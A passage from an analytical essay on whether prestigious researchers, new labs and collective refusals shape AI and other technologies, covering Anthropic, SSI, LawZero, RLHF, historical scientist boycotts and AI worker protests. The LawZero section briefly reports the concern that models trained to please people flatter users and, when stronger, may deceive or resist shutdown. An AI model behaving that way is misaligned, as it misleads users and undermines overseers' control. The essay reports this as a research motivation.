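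What the case shows about prestige depends on when the compute shortage began. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only team member with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. If the shortage became serious only after he fell out with Altman, a respected researcher can get resources while on good terms with the people who control them. If the team was short of chips from the beginning, even Sutskever's standing wasn't enough to get the compute it needed.

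OpenAI later broke up another group with a similar name, the mission alignment team, and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That group's job was to promote the company's mission, so its end is weaker evidence about research priorities, but it again shows how easily managers can dissolve a small team without dismissing anyone.

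The Superalignment team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute had held up the team's more ambitious ideas. The team couldn't carry out those projects without the chips, so OpenAI's managers didn't have to forbid the work.

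## Do investors follow leading researchers to new goals?

Researchers who can't get compute from an employer can leave and ask investors to fund it. Several of the best-known people in AI have done this, so their cases can test whether investors follow leading researchers to new goals. If investors do, a famous researcher should be able to raise money for a goal that the frontier labs neglect, and should still be pursuing that goal afterward.

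A group from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever and two others started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, and Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to start AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs.

A comparison with a frontier lab's spending helps show how much compute their money could buy. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), or about $49 million a day.

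| Organisation | Stated goal | Money raised before a product | Days of Anthropic's 2026 compute bill this would cover | What it has built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit | About $1 billion | 20 | The Claude models |
| SSI | Build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | $3 billion | 61 | No public model by the end of 2025 |
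| AMI Labs | Build AI that understands the physical world | About $1 billion | 21 | Had no product when it raised the money |
| LawZero | Build AI that predicts but has no goals of its own | Over $35 million from donors, over $200 million promised by governments | 5 | Research papers |

These day counts are only a rough guide, because Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers and its own first billion went much further when models were smaller.

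SSI is the clearest case of investors betting on a person. It raised its first $1 billion with about ten employees and told investors it would not be distracted by products. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that $3 billion buys more research than it seems to, because bigger labs use much of their compute to serve customers. But he also said SSI might release systems gradually instead of waiting until it had a superintelligence. One of his co-founders, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta by then. SSI has no public model, so outsiders can't tell whether its work is safer than its rivals'.

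LeCun disagrees with the frontier labs mainly about method. He thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, so AMI is developing world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next in a physical setting. The company hopes to have broadly capable systems in three to five years.

Investors seem to have backed these founders' new methods more readily than their new goals. SSI and AMI could both become very valuable if they succeed, so an investor can back them without caring about safety or LeCun's theory of intelligence. LawZero has no shares to sell and raised far less from private sources. Four organisations are too few to establish a pattern, and the comparison leaves out any famous researchers who failed to raise money.

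### How Anthropic came to compete

Anthropic's founders didn't leave OpenAI to build a different kind of AI. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped create GPT-3, the largest language model of its time. He has said the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute, but that scaling alone would not make them safe. He denies that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its plans to sell its models. He thinks it is more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's.

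Many of Anthropic's first investors already shared the founders' worries. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who funds work on existential risk, led a $124 million round in 2021. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who later went to prison for fraud, supplied most of a $580 million round. These investors were backing a goal as well as people, so Anthropic's early fundraising success is weaker evidence that fame can change what investors want.

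At first, Anthropic tried not to speed up the field. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Anthropic was already planning to earn money when Ivan Vendrov worked there in a junior role, from October 2022 to May 2023. He had expected to help decide how to use the technology for good. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he recalls learning that the company had mostly settled on "boring use cases", such as automating customer support. The revenue would help it raise money for bigger models and more research. He also remembers a recruiter asking him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had done, so the commercial plan doesn't show that the founders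 were after personal wealth. Vendrov was writing from memory more than three years later, and he warns that he saw only a small part of the company.

In 2023, Anthropic told prospective investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That September, it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it has since dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

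Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team, describes how the company's goals changed in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to welcome progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, discusses the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

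### Who controls the company now

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The founders had taken unusual care to keep control. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The filing also says the seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

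Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its mission might lead some investors to discount the shares. Any discount was evidently too small to prevent a record sale. But investors had good reason to expect that pursuing the mission would also help the business for some time.

Outside shareholders can't force the founders to abandon their goal by voting. But most of the changes Zarkesh describes came before there were any public shareholders, so these protections guard against a pressure that had little to do with those changes. Anthropic needed more and more compute to stay at the frontier, and needed customers and investors to pay for it.

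Anthropic's need for capital is still growing. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed. The $80.7 billion net loss reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) came from an accounting change in the value of notes as the company's stock rose, and the business was bringing in cash. But Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its commitments at $441 billion. On either figure, the cash it held and everything raised in the share sale would cover less than half. A company with commitments this large can slow down for a few months, but it would find it very hard to go several years without selling better models.

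### The case for staying ahead, and Zarkesh's objection

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It also argues that researchers need the most capable models to study the most serious dangers, because some of these dangers may not appear in smaller models. A leading company can also set standards for its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which supports this point, though they may have planned to anyway.

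Zarkesh accepts that the founders were sincere but objects to the consequences of the argument. People who believe their company will do more good than its rivals will see falling behind as a loss for the world as well as for the company. They can then easily justify weakening a safety rule to keep up, and will struggle to justify any decision that risks the lead. The argument also depends on distrusting the other labs. According to Zarkesh, this gives people at Anthropic a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because the more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the weaker the case for racing it.

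In a letter, Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers models to copy, and pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh also warns that Anthropic may struggle to support a shared limit on AI progress that favours a competitor. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its base models predict text, which labs normally keep secret. Zarkesh regards this as a real offer of cooperation, but accepts that OpenAI may favour a limit based on these figures out of self-interest.

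This is one person's view, and Zarkesh says it hardened during three months of conversations outside the company. The letter doesn't estimate how fast the other labs would have moved without Anthropic. It also includes counterevidence: Anthropic has let outside evaluators into the company, delayed its next large training run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety work. Anthropic gives something up by making these choices, so the founders' original goal still has some influence. Mowshowitz notes, however, that apart from the embedded evaluators, Anthropic wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

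The objection is most convincing when it explains how a goal can change while the same people remain in charge. The founders' reputations got them a first billion dollars and let them write the rules of their own company. But their strategy required them to keep up with competitors, so those competitors strongly influenced how fast the company moved.

### A safety method becomes a product

The same thing can happen to a technique. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgments instead of a score that a programmer wrote. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, led the 2017 paper that introduced its modern form. His co-authors included Amodei, Jan Leike and Tom Brown, who, like Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. They wanted a way to teach AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't define precisely.

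A person first compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, a second model, called the reward model, learns to give each attempt a score. If it scores two attempts a and b, the chance it assigns to a person preferring the first is

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, correspond to a 73 percent chance that the person will choose the first attempt. If people choose the second more often than the predicted 27 percent, training moves the scores closer together. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model to produce attempts that score highly. In 2017 Christiano's team taught a simulated figure to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

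OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In a 2022 study, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used almost the same method for ChatGPT, which it released that November. Within months, Microsoft had agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI, and Google was hurrying to release a competitor.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible way to make AI safe is for people to judge what a system does and train it on those judgments. He expected this would probably fail for systems whose actions people can't judge well, but researchers had to get the basic version working before they could study the failures. He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly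 as well and companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. In his view, holding it back might have made progress more sudden later, when people discovered what existing models could do.

Christiano's critics replied that ChatGPT had set off a surge of investment and competition, and that RLHF had helped make it pleasant enough for the public to use. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it used a chat format and was easy to try, so a version trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

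This is hard to settle because the other early users of RLHF, DeepMind and Anthropic, also employed safety researchers who favoured it. We therefore can't tell from their work how long companies would have taken to develop it without such researchers. Christiano is probably right that someone would have developed it, since its commercial value was obvious by 2022. But even a year's delay would have meant a later start to the race, and his argument that imitation works nearly as well also weakens the case that safety researchers needed to develop RLHF when they did. Whichever side is right, investors paid for RLHF because it made models useful, and they didn't need to share its developers' purpose.

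### LawZero and public money

Bengio's researchers at LawZero argue in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that training models to please people can produce flattery in today's models and deception or resistance to shutdown in stronger ones. They want to build a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate whether statements are true without trying to achieve anything.

The design in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* centres on the Predictor, which takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability. Its training data separate established facts from things people have said, so a disputed claim goes in only as a record of who made it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Without this rule, it might learn to influence events so that its predictions come true.

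Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the answer would raise the chance of serious harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high. Suppose someone asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor might put the chance at 55 percent, but the system would withhold that number if it estimated that releasing it had a 30 percent chance of causing harm.

LawZero argues mathematically that, under stated assumptions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. The team has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. The papers on LawZero's research page include tests of existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Those tests may help with the design, but they don't show that a Scientist AI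 would work at the frontier.

LawZero was first funded by donors, and governments later offered much more. It had about $30 million from donors at its launch, and a grant took the total above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will use the money to open a Berlin office and secure its own compute in Canada through two data centre companies. Bengio (2026) put the commitment at more than $200 million and said he had a plan to secure "billions more", in an essay that also urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs.

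That commitment would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about four days. It is still a large sum for research, and enough to test parts of the design on models of moderate size. But LawZero would need far more to train a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models, and even more to keep up as those models grow.

Bengio's reputation persuaded funders to support a goal that offers them no profit, but the governments also had their own reasons. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents cooperation with LawZero as part of an effort to depend less on foreign technology. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government and market pressure, but it now relies on two governments for most of its money. A new minister could lose interest in safety, or want a national competitor to ChatGPT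 instead.

LawZero also expects other developers to use Scientist AI to check their agents and block harmful actions. If this works, companies could sell agents that are now too risky to release, much as RLHF helped them sell language models. Bengio could then speed up the companies he wants to slow down, even if LawZero keeps its goal.

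## When scientists refused to build something, did it stay unbuilt?

Researchers who object to a technology can also refuse to work on it and ask their colleagues to do the same. Unlike Bengio or Anthropic's founders, they don't have to raise money, but they need others to hold back too. An agreement to hold back is a collective refusal. Physicists tried to keep discoveries about nuclear fission secret in 1939 and 1940 and boycotted a missile defence programme in 1985. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974, and since 2024 they have tried to prevent the creation of a new kind of bacterium.

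### Fission secrecy, 1939–40

In January 1939, physicists in the United States learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it starts a chain reaction, which could power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history drawing on the participants' papers and interviews.

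Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, on February 2. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, Szilard wrote more tentatively that some restriction might be necessary and that he would send a cable if people agreed on one. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

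By then Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back the Columbia papers if most of his colleagues wanted to. At the end of March, Szilard and a friend cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and an American group in Washington supported the plan.

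Joliot refused. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to a single letter that had appeared in a journal. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would comply. Publishing second might make it harder for him to raise money for nuclear power. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees rather than from Fermi or another leading American scientist, and a news release had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced his result.

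In their next paper, his team estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of those neutrons causes another fission. If each fission releases 3.5 neutrons, 29 percent of them must cause another, compared with half under Columbia's estimate of two. The true average is about 2.5. The French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it.

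American physicists tried again in 1940, after war had begun in Europe, and succeeded. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Later that year German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee withheld the sensitive ones and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would keep the credit. The US government had told the physicists to arrange any censorship themselves.

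Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany spent far less on nuclear research than the United States did, so it might not have built a bomb in time anyway. The physicists who kept the result secret were also not refusing to make a weapon, and several of them went on to help build the bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945.

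### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Some feared that a modified bacterium could escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974 to discuss the danger.

That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique and had as much to lose from a delay as anyone.

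Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed the pause. That's hard to confirm, because someone could have done a forbidden experiment in secret. But nobody could have published the results without admitting to the breach, which removed most of the reason to do one.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. The scientists also agreed to keep putting off the most dangerous experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health,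 which paid for much of American biology, made similar rules, with four levels of physical containment, a condition of its grants. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By the end of 1982, regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The biologists delayed part of their field by months and then worked under limits. Berg's group had asked people to wait, which is a much smaller request than asking them to give something up. The pause held, but it may not have prevented any harm, because the hazards turned out to be smaller than many had feared.

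### The missile defence pledge, 1985–86

President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. In the spring of 1985, its managers invited university scientists to take part and received about 3,000 inquiries, which they publicised as a sign of academic enthusiasm. Physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell University responded with a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money.

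By October, a majority of the physics faculty at each of 12 universities had signed the pledge, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that the organisers had 6,500 signatures the following May, including 57 percent of the faculty in the top 20 US physics departments. Kogut, an organiser at Illinois, later put the total at nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. More than 500 British scientists made a similar promise, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

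Most physicists seem to have shared the signers' opposition to SDI. Physics Today (1986) reported a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, who opposed SDI by nearly two to one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the programme, paid for the poll, but a random sample is still better evidence of physicists' views than a petition. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* reports that scientists who supported SDI also had a petition, with around 90 signatures.

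Signing could mean giving up research money. A physicist quoted in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985) said that the military was "where the money is these days", and that other research money was getting tight. Jack Ruina shared the signers' concern about SDI's goals but objected to the boycott. His *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. A voluntary pledge restrains people less than a university ban does, but a junior physicist in a department where most professors had signed might not have felt free to apply for SDI money.

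People on both sides of the boycott told the Los Angeles Times that it was unlikely to cripple the programme. SDI's managers could do without most physicists as long as enough were willing, and they could give much of the work to weapons laboratories and defence companies. Peter Hagelstein, who had designed the X-ray laser that helped inspire SDI, resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*. The laboratory nevertheless continued to work on the laser for several years.

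The critics had more hope of influencing Congress, which gave Reagan less than he asked for but still raised SDI's budget from $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. In 1993, after the Cold War had ended, the Clinton administration closed the programme in its original form and concentrated on defence against shorter-range missiles.

Nobody built Reagan's shield, but the limits of the technology were probably a more important reason than the pledge. Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that a study by the American Physical Society had cast doubt on several of SDI's basic assumptions about laser and particle-beam weapons. In a survey of members of the National Academy of Sciences, 78 percent of respondents strongly doubted that a defence could be cost-effective and survive an attack. If they were right, the shield would have failed even with every physicist's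 help. The physicists also did not end the demand for a shield. In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a new one that was to include interceptors in space.

### Mirror life, from 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars in its DNA. A few biologists hoped to make bacteria entirely from the opposite forms, both out of curiosity and because such cells might produce useful drugs.

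In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Several of them explained in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards this. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants.

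A 1992 letter in *Science* had already given a similar warning, as Smith (2025) noted in *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop. Public funders in the United States, the European Union and China still paid for mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that researchers in the field had mostly assumed mirror bacteria would interact too little with other life to be harmful, and that many of them signed the 2024 warning after discussing the risks in depth. Persuading them was probably easier because nobody had to change their values.

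The refusal seems to be holding. According to an article in Think Global Health, no scientist was known to still have the goal of creating mirror life. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. However, WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. WHO may have been referring to projects that have since stopped, or to work on mirror proteins and DNA, which continues for other reasons. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026) stated that mirror life did not yet exist and might be possible in 10 to 30 years.

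Governments have started to support the scientists' refusal. In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who apply for federal money must declare in writing whether their project counts as dangerous research of this kind, and those who fail to report it can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. A review body may randomly audit up to 25 percent of the "no" declarations each year, so a false one will probably escape a random audit. Stopping privately funded work would take a new law. No government had passed one by September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

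Other institutions have done less or only made recommendations. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, while UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium.

Some scientists think even a moratorium would be premature. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". In practice, scientists disagree about where to stop. Mirror proteins may be useful as medicines and can't reproduce, but better ways to make them would also help someone trying to build a whole mirror bacterium. Biologists fairly easily gave up an organism that none of them could make, but they will probably find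 it harder to give up the useful steps towards it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who refused | Who could replace them | Who controlled the money | Could others see a breach? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Szilard's circle, then most American fission researchers | Joliot's team in 1939; scientists in Germany and elsewhere | Universities and institutes, later governments | Yes, if someone published; no, if someone leaked a result privately | Built in the United States, perhaps delayed in Germany |
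| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Berg's group, then the whole field | Many trained molecular biologists | Mostly public funders | Usually, once someone published | Delayed by months, then limited in use |
| Missile defence, 1985–86 | Nearly 7,000 scientists, mainly academics | Weapons laboratories, companies and other academics | Congress and the Defense Department | Often, because colleagues would notice a grant | Original shield never built, probably for other reasons |
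| Mirror life, from 2024 | All the researchers known to have pursued it | Nobody yet, but more people as techniques improve | Mostly public funders | Partly; a private laboratory could hide the work | Not built so far |

These are famous cases, and a different selection could suggest a different conclusion. Weart notes that attempts to keep a secret are hard to observe. If a scientist thinks of something dangerous and tells nobody, historians have nothing to find, so small successes are probably missing from the record. The table also leaves out many failures. For example, in 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. President Harry Truman ordered work on it to go ahead three months later, and the United States tested one in 1952.

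Scientists also refuse more readily when they don't expect the technology to work. This makes refusal look more powerful than it is, because a technology that doesn't work will usually stay unbuilt anyway. The missile defence example clearly has this problem, and the mirror life example may too. A better test would be a technology that worked, had a rich sponsor, and that most of the people able to build it persistently refused to build. Recombinant DNA worked and was soon valuable, but the biologists held off only briefly.

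Restraint held for American fission research in 1940, for recombinant DNA and, so far, for mirror life. In all three cases, leading researchers in the field asked for restraint or at least went along with it. Prestige can therefore help discourage work on a problem, though it usually attracts people to it. Szilard had foreseen the danger of fission years before anyone else, but he had little standing in 1939, and Weart thinks the French would have taken his plan for restraint more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

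The people who held back also gave up fairly little. Physicists who delayed publication at Breit's request would keep the credit for their discoveries, and Berg's colleagues could do other experiments while they waited. Mirror biologists can still study mirror molecules, which is a small change of topic by the standards of Myers's grant study. Szilard had recognized by 1940 that it mattered how much people gave up, when he suggested extra pay for young physicists who couldn't publish, since they had not yet made their names.

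A refusal may also be more likely to hold if only a few groups can do the work. If each group independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement (an invented figure), the chance that all of them kept it would be 73 percent with three groups but only 4 percent with 30. But in March 1939, only the teams in Paris and New York were doing the crucial neutron experiments, and they still couldn't agree.

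Journals and public funders made restraint easier to maintain because they could reject work from anyone who ignored the agreement. The missile defence pledge had no such support, because the government that paid for the research wanted the shield. Researchers at a frontier lab are in a similar position, since their employer controls the compute and can sell what they build without submitting it to a journal.

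## What have protests and refusals by AI workers changed?

AI workers who object to a project can't rely on journals or public funders to support them, as biologists could in 1974. They have to make it damaging for their employer to ignore them. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviewed campaigns by AI researchers and other technology workers between 2013 and 2019, and argued that AI workers were in a good position to do this.

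Haydn Belfield explained the campaigns partly by bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses. AI companies must constantly maintain their products, and many sell to consumers, who may react to bad publicity. The companies also need highly skilled workers, who were in short supply in 2019. AI workers also seemed willing to act on their views. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. But employers had an advantage because few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed agreements that kept them from speaking publicly, even after they left.

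Belfield also credited a shared culture. AI researchers went to the same conferences, published on the same free websites and had similar ideas about professional responsibility. Belfield described employees as veto players on military AI, meaning that governments and managers couldn't make work on autonomous weapons widespread without the employees' consent.

Belfield thought that many AI workers, perhaps most, opposed military work, but this may have overstated how much they agreed. In CSET's survey of AI professionals from about the same time, more respondents viewed Pentagon-funded projects positively than negatively, though they were less keen on battlefield projects.

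A protest can change a company's leadership, including how it treats staff, and public policy, including which laws the company supports. It can also change the permitted uses of a model. Changes to the capabilities a company trains matter most for the direction of AI, but examples are hard to find.

### Maven, KAIST and the OpenAI revolt

Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

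These concessions were real, but they affected Google more than the Pentagon, because other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work on Maven. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the weapons promise from its website in February 2025. Within months of the Maven victory, two Google employees protesting against a secret plan for a censored search engine in China had warned that having to fight each new project amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (quoted in Belfield).

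Also in April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). They believed one of its research centres was working on autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and they refused to collaborate with any part of the institute. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The boycotters were asking for a limit on what an institution would develop, which is rare. But Belfield describes KAIST's statement as a clarification, so KAIST may never have planned to build the weapons.

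The most powerful staff action so far took place in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. He was back within days. The employees had nearly every advantage Belfield would have wanted, since almost everyone took part, they had somewhere to go, and the company could hardly have continued without them. They also had a financial motive, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Their action changed the company's leadership, but it's doubtful that nine in ten of them would have united behind a request to train anything differently.

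### Pentagon contracts in 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products.

Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the Pentagon permission for those two uses. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on. It also reported that more than 100 Google AI employees made similar demands in a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already expressed support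 for Anthropic's position.

Fortune reported that the open letter had nearly 900 signatures by March 10. Employees of rival companies had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had left over the dispute.

The signers didn't get what they wanted. In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against that deal too. By then OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had made similar agreements, according to Nolan, and only Anthropic had refused.

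Google's staff lost in 2026 after winning in 2018, partly because fewer of them protested. The Maven letter had about five times as many signatures as the letter against the April deal. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. The Pentagon had also just shown that it would punish a company that refused.

General-purpose models may also have weakened the workers' position. Maven required engineers to do military work, so an engineer who refused was withholding something the Pentagon wanted. By 2026, Google's researchers had already built Gemini for general use, so the company only had to permit military use. A DeepMind researcher who refuses military work but keeps improving Gemini is still improving a model the military uses. This is a serious problem for Belfield's description of employees as veto players,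 although Belfield was writing about research on autonomous weapons, which these contracts don't necessarily involve.

Anthropic's refusal restricted how the military could use Claude but did not change Claude's abilities. The company's leadership made the decision, with some support from employees. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response, which was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one made under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

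### A union at Google DeepMind

After the Google deal, staff at DeepMind's London office tried to change the condition that Belfield thought favoured employers. In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with their union and another, Unite. Only existing members voted, so the result doesn't measure support among other staff.

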